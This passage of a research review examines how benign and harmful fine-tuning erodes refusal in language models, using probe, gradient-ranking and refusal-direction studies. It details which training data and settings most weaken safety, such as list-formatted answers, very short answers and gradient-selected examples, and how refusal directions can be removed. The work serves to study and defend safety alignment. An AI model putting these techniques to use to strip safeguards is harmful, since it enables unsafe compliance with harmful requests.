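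Chance in training also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run five times and changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on Dolly complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Even repeated tests of one fine-tuned model gave different rates when it sampled its answers with some randomness. Guo and colleagues' two runs per setting are enough to establish that refusal collapsed, but too few to show that the Align-256 copy of Llama, at 85.7%, is more fragile than the original model, at 75.4%.

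A safety judge can misclassify a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained models on multiple-choice science questions whose correct outputs were single letters. After this training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave largely incoherent, single-character answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single character gives no useful help with such requests. The measured harmfulness of the best-scoring version rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Guo and colleagues used a different judge, but the same error could affect the results for their most damaged models, which scored near chance on MMLU.

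Vishnubhotla and colleagues object more generally to experiments that choose training settings without checking whether the resulting model is useful. They used LoRA and selected the version of each model with the best accuracy on its new task. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of science problems rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, while its harmfulness rate fell slightly, from 5.1% to 3.6%. On several tasks, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore report a loss of safety that might not appear in the most accurate version. The results also depended on the safety test. After training on GSM8K, the same Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

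Guo and colleagues' results may depend most on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and lowered its ASR from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings. Its MT-Bench score stayed about the same. At a high learning rate of 0.00005, which Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, the ASR stayed high however long training lasted. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how much models forget their safety training. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase, so their rates are rough, but the improvement is large.

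They reduced the ASR further, to about 3%, by averaging the weights over the course of training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is their running average, and $\eta$, a number below 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The average stays closer to the original model than the latest weights do. Averaging protects refusal without any safety examples, which suggests that much of the damage comes from moving the weights further than the new task requires. This fits both ordinary forgetting and a fragile refusal mechanism, since smaller weight changes would preserve refusal in either case.

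### Which benign data do the damage

Benign datasets of similar size and difficulty can do different amounts of damage, so forgetting doesn't depend only on how much a model trains. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that the small Llama model had written itself. Training on these answers did far less harm than training on the originals, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough to cause the loss. They reasonably attribute the difference to the newness of the original answers. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should also change the weights less. The experiment doesn't show whether the original answers did more harm because they changed the weights in a different direction or only because they changed them more.

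The format of training answers can affect safety even when their subject stays the same. He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as numbered or bulleted lists, sometimes just by adding "1." at the start. The ASR after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They think such data make the model open its answer with the first item of a list instead of an apology. The ASR was also high after training on random mathematics examples from Alpaca (56.3%) and random examples from GSM8K (41.0%). Cao and colleagues, who used LoRA on newer models, found GSM8K mostly harmless, so how harmful a format is depends on the model and training method.

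Training on very short answers also does damage. Guan and colleagues found that training on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more harmful, though the model's answers became too short to give much practical help. Lists and very short answers have little in common except that neither begins like a refusal. This fits the prediction that data that change how answers begin should cause a routing failure, but it also fits the simpler idea that the model has learned a new style with no room for an apology.

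Researchers have also tried to find the harmful examples from their gradients. A gradient $g(z)$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the model's error on example $z$ fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. If a model takes one small training step on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, its error on another example $z'$ falls by about

$$\eta \; g(z) \cdot g(z')$$

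If $z'$ is a harmful request with a compliant answer and the product is positive, training on $z$ makes that answer more probable. This is the idea behind "gradient conflict", the theory that safety breaks because some benign examples change the weights in ways that counteract safety training.

A ranking based only on harmful answers can be misleading, because the same training step may also make refusals more probable. Suppose a benign example has the gradient (1, 2), a compliant answer to a harmful request has (2, 1), and a refusal has (3, 1). The benign example's dot product is 4 with the compliant answer and 5 with the refusal, so training on it favours the refusal slightly more. He and colleagues therefore subtracted the product for refusals from the product for compliant answers. They tested both rankings by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked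 examples.

| Ranking | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to safe answers | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

*ASR after training on each subset, from He and colleagues. Random subsets gave 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly.*

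The one-sided ranking failed because the examples it placed furthest from harmful ones did at least as much damage as the closest ones. The two-sided ranking worked well on Alpaca, where its lowest-ranked examples did less damage than random ones. On Dolly, its lowest-ranked examples still did somewhat more damage than random ones.

These results matter for Guo and colleagues' main argument against gradient conflict. They trained Llama on 100 "low-conflict" Alpaca examples and still got attack success rates of 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. However, they chose the low-conflict examples only by similarity to harmful answers, and that ranking had already failed in He and colleagues' tests. The examples may have conflicted with refusal in ways the ranking missed.

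Guo and colleagues also tried a ranking from Guan and colleagues, which starts from the product of an example's gradient with itself, $g(z) \cdot g(z)$. This product measures how strongly the example moves the weights, but not whether it pushes against refusal. Because it favoured very short answers, Guan and colleagues added a term that rewards length. Their 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples raised average harmfulness to 3.47 out of 5, close to the 3.55 from openly harmful data. Guo and colleagues used the lowest-ranked examples and got ASRs between 61.8% and 70.6%. For the Align-10k copy, these examples were worse than random ones.

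So Guo and colleagues showed that random benign data can break refusal in their models, without an attacker selecting the worst examples, but not that data free of gradient conflict can do so. He and colleagues' own measurements give some support to that stronger claim. On average, random Alpaca examples had gradients that pointed slightly away from those of harmful answers, yet training on them still raised the ASR. But the measurements leave out the gradients of refusals and cover only the start of training. Running the two-sided ranking on Guo and colleagues' models would test the claim more directly.

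Wang and colleagues argue that comparing only the extremes reveals little about the many examples in between. They score every example by how far a training step on it would move the weights in the danger direction, minus how far it would move them in the safety direction. They also scale the steps to equal size, because short answers otherwise score too high. Their method resembles He and colleagues' two-sided ranking, but the same doubts apply about what the two directions represent.

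Other researchers compare whole datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) link the loss of safety to similarity between alignment data and fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. Of the three datasets they compared, ORCA, a collection of instructions with answers, was the most similar to a public safety dataset and the least harmful. However, the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale where identical data score 1, and they doubt that it explains much. After training on about 50,000 examples from either ORCA or Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had nearly equal scores on MT-Bench (5.04 with ORCA and 4.98 with Alpaca), but its ASR was 0.19% with ORCA and 18.46% with Alpaca.

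## Testing whether the model still recognises harmful requests

Cao and colleagues tested 138 fine-tuned models to see whether benign fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. If it does, frozen probes should fail at the request token, especially in the most compliant models.

### How a frozen probe works

The team first ran 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests through the aligned model, before any fine-tuning. The harmful requests came from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets. The harmless ones came from Dolly and Alpaca, and none appeared in the later training data. At every layer, the team recorded the residual stream at the request token and at the template token. They fitted probes on 432 requests of each kind and kept the other 288 of each for testing.

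Each probe is a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each coordinate of the vector. It first standardises the vector by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then computes a score

$$s(x) = w \cdot \tilde{x} + b$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the standardised vector, $w$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is an offset. A score above zero means "harmful". Every layer and token position has its own probe. The researchers then freeze the whole probe, including the averages and standard deviations, fine-tune the model, and apply the old probe to the new model's vectors.

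Two numbers summarise the result. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The separation $d'$ measures how far apart the two groups are:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. If harmful requests average 6, harmless ones average −2, and each group has a spread of 1, then $d'$ is 8. If the harmful average falls to 2, $d'$ halves to 4, but the AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.998 for bell-shaped scores. Cao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on retention, the fine-tuned model's $d'$ divided by the aligned model's. They report its median over the deeper layers, from halfway through the network almost to the end.

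A frozen probe tests whether the aligned model's encoding of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests still works after fine-tuning. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model can detect the distinction even if its encoding has changed. If fine-tuning has only rotated a feature, for example, the frozen probe may no longer read it, while a new probe can learn its new direction. A frozen probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning erased the distinction. Nor does it prove that the model can no longer use the distinction, because fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which may have adapted to the new encoding. A frozen probe that still works is much more informative, because it shows that the distinction is present in its old form.

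### The results at the two tokens

The team trained eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using LoRA on five benign datasets, three times per dataset. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models.

Nearly all the weakening of refusal came from training on general instruction data. In the seven main models, LoRA training weakened refusal in every run on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. Training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, never weakened it. Training on GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart.

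The frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests at the request token in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and retention between 0.97 and 1.13. Median retention was 1.03 in models whose refusal had weakened and 1.01 in the others, so it did not show the drop we would expect if fine-tuning had erased the models' recognition of harmful requests. The probes worked even on a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

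In the models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning moved a request's vector by a median of about half the distance between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. But a probe detects movement only in the direction of its weights, and the two groups stayed as far apart in that direction as before.

The template token gave a different picture. There the probes kept a median of 0.38 of their separation where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had not. The gap between the two groups' average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size in the weakened models, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing one by the other gives

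$$\frac{0.53}{1.30} \approx 0.41$$

which is close to the reported 0.38. The two need not match exactly, because a ratio of medians differs from a median of ratios. The gap shrank because harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. With the aligned model's threshold, the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request token. It still ranked the two groups well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

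The spread grew because the scores of some harmful requests moved much further than those of others. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template token, and the model complied. The score for a request about using stolen personal information for fraud stayed near 1, and the model refused. The score for a third request, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its standard refusal. A lower score evidently makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

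The same pattern held across the weakened models. The harmful requests they answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the request token, the answered requests still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores barely predicted which requests the weakened models would answer, so fine-tuning did not simply make them answer requests that were already borderline.

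Across all 138 models, those whose compliance rose more tended to keep less separation at the template token (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The relationship is less useful for comparing different base models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation while compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, but some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 after a rise of at most 8 points.

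The separation also fell early. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, it had fallen to a median of 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its final 22 points. This order would be expected if the change at the template token caused the loss of refusal. It would also appear if the same weight updates produced both effects, but refusal failed only after the weights had changed more.

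These results contradict the claim in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) that text models lose detection along with refusal. Its experiments were on three audio models. Benign training raised their attack success rates from single digits to as much as 87% but, by the researchers' account, left detection intact. The part of each model that turns sound into vectors was frozen during training, which guarantees only that the language model receives the same input as before. The text results suggest that detection can survive even without a frozen part.

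### What the two tokens carry

The contrast makes sense if the two tokens hold different information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in aligned models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They took a model's internal states for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, then checked which group its states resembled when it made a mistake. When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its state resembled the harmful group at the request token but the answered group at the template token. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern, so the request token tracked harm and the template token tracked whether the model would refuse.

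The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the request token and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction to the model's states made it refuse harmless requests.

To tell the two effects apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, it replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

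The conclusion about the harmfulness direction is well supported, but the one about refusal is weaker. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction promotes words that mean refusal, depending on the context. Since "No" is such a word, the refusal direction might produce it whatever the model's judgement, and in the team's slides it does so even for a request about making a bomb. Rewording the question so that "No" means "harmful" would help to distinguish an effect on the model's judgement from an effect on its wording.

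Cao and colleagues found a similar difference between the template and request tokens when they tested their probes on new requests. In the aligned models, the probe at the template token flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that aligned models tend to refuse. The probe at the request token flagged only 1% to 6% of these harmless requests. So the template token seems to reflect a tendency to refuse, and benign fine-tuning reduces that tendency more than it changes how the model represents the request.

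Even before fine-tuning, the probe on the request token also flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests with its threshold unchanged. A company that used it to screen requests would therefore miss about half or more. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a request's state with the harmful and harmless groups. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

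### Harm or wording

A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with harm. If the harmful requests in a test are longer than the harmless ones, or come from a source with its own style, the probe may learn to detect length or style instead. Cao and colleagues repeated their measurements with different probes and requests.

| Measurement | Request token, refusal weakened | Request token, refusal kept | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal kept |
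|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe fitted again on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests matched in length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

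*Median retention in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The last row is a control that has nothing to do with harm.*

The results hardly changed on 202 pairs of requests with equal word counts, so length doesn't explain them. At the template token, harmfulness lost more separation than the request-length control where refusal had weakened, and less than the control where refusal had survived. The harmfulness readout at that token therefore follows refusal in a way that general disturbance doesn't explain.

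Refitting the probe raised retention at the template token from 0.38 to 0.67. Some of the apparent damage there is therefore a change in how the model encodes the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The rest is a loss of separation that even a new linear probe can't recover.

Results were less consistent on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words. Retention at the template token fell only to 0.80 overall, and in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B the models with weakened refusal kept slightly more separation than those that still refused. This may be because an aligned model already leans toward refusing some of the safe prompts, so it has less separation to lose.

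The most serious reason to doubt the near-perfect scores is that the probe did worse on requests from new sources. The team tested it on harmful requests from StrongReject and JailbreakBench, and on ordinary requests from two public collections of instructions and conversations. Even in the aligned models, AUROC at the request token fell to between 0.83 and 0.96. After fine-tuning that weakened refusal, the probe kept a median of 84% of its separation at that token, so the readout there is not fully intact on these requests, but the loss at the template token was much greater.

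The choice of test sets helps explain the drop. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a classifier based only on word counts separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. Cao and colleagues drew most of their harmful requests from AdvBench and some of their harmless ones from Alpaca. A score near 1 on such data is weak evidence that a model understands harm, because differences in vocabulary are almost enough to tell the requests apart.

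Probes can detect more than vocabulary on tests where vocabulary is not enough. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only the text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on a second set, where they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The signal that survives fine-tuning may therefore reflect both whether a request is harmful and how harmful it sounds.

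### After harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is a tougher test because it trains the model directly against refusing. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six aligned models on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Refusal rates fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. The researchers then applied frozen probes to the last token of the whole prompt, at four depths in each model after each of three training runs, for a total of 72 readings.

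The ranking largely survived. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and beat a classifier based on word counts in 67 of the 72 readings. Both groups of requests came from the same dataset, which makes this test harder to pass on style alone. However, the team tested the frozen probes on the same requests they had used to fit them. A stricter test used entirely new requests on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC there ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counts, so the weakest reading was barely better than counting words.

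The aligned model's threshold did much worse. Its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 readings, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy can fall even when the ranking doesn't change. Suppose three harmful requests score 2, 3 and 4, three harmless ones score −4, −3 and −2, and the threshold is zero. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUROC remains 1. But all the scores are now below zero, so the probe classifies every request as harmless and is right only half the time.

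Lee and colleagues moved the cut-off so that about 5% of a sample of harmless requests would exceed it, which requires no harmful examples. On the new requests, this raised average accuracy across the two groups from 60.2% to 71.3%. A detector with that accuracy would still make many mistakes.

They read only the end of the prompt, where benign fine-tuning also does damage. Zhao and colleagues report that training a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on its internal signal of harmfulness at the request token. Together, the two studies suggest that even training meant to remove refusal leaves most of the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests in place.

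### A distinction older than safety training

The distinction may survive because it existed before safety training. Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes inside three pretrained models without safety training, and inside their aligned versions, using identical input tokens. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the pretrained models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.944 before safety training and 0.972 after, so the pretrained model already had about 94% of the aligned model's margin over chance.

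The way a model encodes harmfulness also carries over to its fine-tuned versions. Tsatsos fitted probes on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to the developers' chat versions and to versions trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with another model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, which leaves at least $\cos 35^\circ \approx 0.82$ of the original component. AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, so a probe from a model with no safety training worked about as well in a model that had it.

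Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured what the later training did add. They compared 18 pretrained models with their chat versions and tracked two things through the layers: how well a probe could read harmfulness, and how strongly the current state favoured refusal. For the second measure, they converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $R$ and $C$ are sets of words that typically begin refusals and compliant answers, the evidence for refusal is

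$$\log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

Harmfulness was not systematically easier to read in the chat versions than in the pretrained models. But in all 18 pairs, the chat version's MLPs increased the evidence for refusing harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, more than the pretrained model's MLPs did. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before chat training and 64% afterwards.

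The main comparison is slightly uneven because the team read the pretrained models at the end of a plain prompt and the chat models at the end of their template. When they used the same input and position for six of the pairs, the MLPs' contribution still increased in all six, though its distribution across the layers varied. The result also fits the damage from benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues probed the attention and MLP outputs separately and found the largest loss in the MLP outputs at the template token.

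A probe that still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning therefore mostly tests what the model learned in pretraining. It could be perfectly accurate even if the model had lost everything safety training added.

Suppose that, on requests from unseen sources, a pretrained model separates harmful from harmless with a $d'$ of 1.70, safety training raises this to 2.00, and benign fine-tuning lowers it to 1.68. Fine-tuning would then have removed all the separation that safety training added, even though retention would be 0.84 (1.68/2.00), the median that Cao and colleagues found. Their results can't rule this out because they did not measure the pretrained versions of their models. Applying the same probes to those versions would show how much of the separation came from safety training.

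The probe results are strong evidence that benign fine-tuning does not make chat models unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that fine-tuning makes models forget their safety training, if that training mainly taught them how to respond to harmful requests.

### When the boundary itself collapsed

A study of guard classifiers, models that screen requests on behalf of another model, reports the opposite result. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three of them with a form of LoRA on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the final layer, at the last token. Their separation score resembles $d'$, but uses distances across the whole vector:

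$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{distance between the two class averages}}{\text{spread of harmful prompts} + \text{spread of harmless prompts}}$$

| Measurement | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | LlamaGuard-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Outputs that neither refuse nor comply | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
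| Separation score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

*Results from Hossain and colleagues, before and after training on Alpaca.*

Only IBM's Granite Guardian collapsed completely. LlamaGuard-3 lost about a quarter of its separation score. WildGuard refused less, but its score rose slightly. Its two classes moved closer together, but the spread within them shrank by about the same proportion, so the boundary was no less clear. WildGuard therefore looks more like the chat models, which still distinguish harmful from harmless requests even though their outputs change.

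The behavioural figures are rough. Hossain and colleagues used only 20 harmful prompts, so each accounts for five percentage points, and they identified refusals by searching the outputs for keywords. LlamaGuard-3 is a guard classifier, which labels requests rather than declining them. It "refused" only 5% of the prompts before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the keyword search missed much of what it was doing. The internal measurements used 40 harmful prompts and 40 factual questions, but only 38 of the prompts and 20 of the questions were distinct, and the two groups differ in much more than harmfulness.

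Granite Guardian's collapse is also suspiciously complete. A distance of 0.00 means that, on average, the model's final state was the same for a request about making weapons and a factual question. The model may have lost every distinction between prompts, not just this one. The training doesn't look drastic enough to explain that. It consisted of about 190 updates at a tenth of the learning rate that Cao and colleagues used for LoRA, although it also adapted the MLPs. A numerical fault could also produce a distance of 0.00. Repeating the run and probing for an unrelated property, such as prompt length or topic, would help to distinguish a loss of safety from a broken model.

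Hossain and colleagues explain the collapse with a "specialization hypothesis", suggesting that guard models are efficient but fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. As evidence, they report that the change within a 32-dimensional "safety subspace" was 77% as large as the total change in Granite Guardian's activations. But they built that subspace partly from the directions in which prompts vary most for any reason, so a general disturbance could also show up there. The figure was still 65% in WildGuard, which kept its separation. They did not measure the change in a subspace of the same size built from an unrelated distinction, which would help show whether the damage was specific to safety.

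A classifier might differ from a chat model for simpler reasons. A guard model forms its verdict at the last token. When it trains on Alpaca, that position has to produce the first word of a helpful answer instead, and the new data doesn't reward keeping harmful and harmless prompts apart there. Chat models also lose separation at the same kind of position, but their distinction survives earlier, at the request token, which Hossain and colleagues did not measure separately. Granite Guardian may have lost the distinction throughout, or it may have lost it only at the last token and kept a readable distinction at the request token. Running the frozen-probe test at both tokens would show which happened.

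### Decodable does not mean used

A working probe shows that the model's states contain a distinction, not that the model uses it. For example, a frozen probe could still read request length at the request token almost as well after fine-tuning as before, but this is not evidence that length determines whether a model refuses.

A probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning has removed the signal the model used to refuse. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the later layers refuse whenever the second coordinate is 1. If fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to 0 for every request, the model stops refusing, but a probe on the first coordinate still separates the requests perfectly. The probe's success doesn't show that fine-tuning left the signal intact and broke its link to refusal, because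 the first coordinate never had such a link.

Cao and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about either token. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues do provide causal evidence for aligned models, because adding the harmfulness direction changed both the model's answer about harm and whether it complied. The experiments do not establish whether the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes, or whether the direction has the same effect after benign fine-tuning. To find out, researchers have to change the internal state of a fine-tuned model and see whether it starts refusing again.

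## Measuring how the refusal direction moves

Frozen probes test whether a fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. To test for damage to the refusal mechanism itself, researchers measure whether the directions that control refusal have moved and how strongly harmful requests still activate them. These measurements support the claim that fine-tuning affects safety in particular only if refusal directions change more than unrelated ones.

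### Directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and template token, they computed the difference between the two average states:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the residual stream for prompt $p$, $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $S$ is the set of harmless ones. This gave them many candidate directions per model. They tested each candidate on other instructions and chose one based on how well removing it prevented refusals and adding it caused them. Removing a direction means deleting the part of each state that lies along it. For example, if $r$ points along the first coordinate, the state (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

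They then tested the chosen direction in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 new harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the researchers removed and added the direction themselves, this is causal evidence and not just a correlation.

Refusal involves more than one direction, though. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent, instead of averaging, to find directions that increase refusal when added and stop it when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then looked for refusal cones, built from perpendicular directions, in which every direction has these effects. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found working cones with up to five dimensions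 in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When the team removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions that stay unchanged at every layer when another is removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once weakened refusal further, which suggests that they contribute separately. This search finds directions that can control refusal, but the model may not normally rely on all of them.

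These results show that two perpendicular directions can both control refusal. Even if fine-tuning turned the refusal direction by 90 degrees, the new direction might work as well as the old one, so a rotation alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning broke the refusal mechanism.

### Four measurements

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used four quantities to follow the refusal cone through fine-tuning. Let $B_0$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the aligned model's cone, and let $h$ be the state for a harmful request. The projection onto the original cone's directions is

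$$z = B_0^\top h$$

and its length $\|z\|$ measures how strongly the request activates them. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the state and its projection, which simplifies to

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|B_0^\top h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Suppose the cone's directions lie along the first two coordinate axes and a request's state is (3, 4, 12). The state's projection onto those directions is (3, 4), which has length 5. The whole state has length 13, so the alignment is 5/13, or about 0.38.

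For the third quantity, they find the refusal cone again in the fine-tuned model, with directions $B_t$, and compare the two subspaces:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, which here equals the sum of the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. For example, if one direction of a two-direction cone stays fixed and the other turns 60 degrees out of the original plane, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the drift is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$.

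The interference score concerns the training itself. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in a harmful request's state that would reduce the training loss fastest. The score is the share of its length that lies along the original refusal directions:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{\|B_0 B_0^\top \Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|}$$

The score is 1 if training pushes the state entirely within the refusal subspace and 0 if it pushes the state only in other directions.

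All four quantities ignore sign. The projection (−3, −4) has the same length as (3, 4), although the first points away from refusal. If every direction in the cone reversed, the drift would be zero, because the subspace would be the same.

### The result with ten harmful examples

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. The detailed figures come from representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains small edits to the model's hidden states without changing its weights. The measurements rose or fell under LoRA as they did under ReFT.

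| Checkpoint | Projection length | Alignment | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

*Results from Asif and Mohammadi Amiri. Projection length is relative to the aligned model.*

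Every measurement worsened steadily as the ASR rose. The cone had four directions, each of which can add at most 0.25 to the drift, so the final drift of 0.31 means at least two of them moved. If all four turned equally, each turned by about 46 degrees.

The four measurements are less independent than they seem. Alignment is the projection's length divided by the length of the whole state. It fell to 69% of its starting value while the projection fell to 68%, so the two columns give nearly the same information.

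Drift was greatest at layer 16, halfway through the 32-layer network, and smaller at layers 8 (0.21) and 24 (0.22). Guo and colleagues instead place the damage in the last layers, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report no measurements beyond layer 24.

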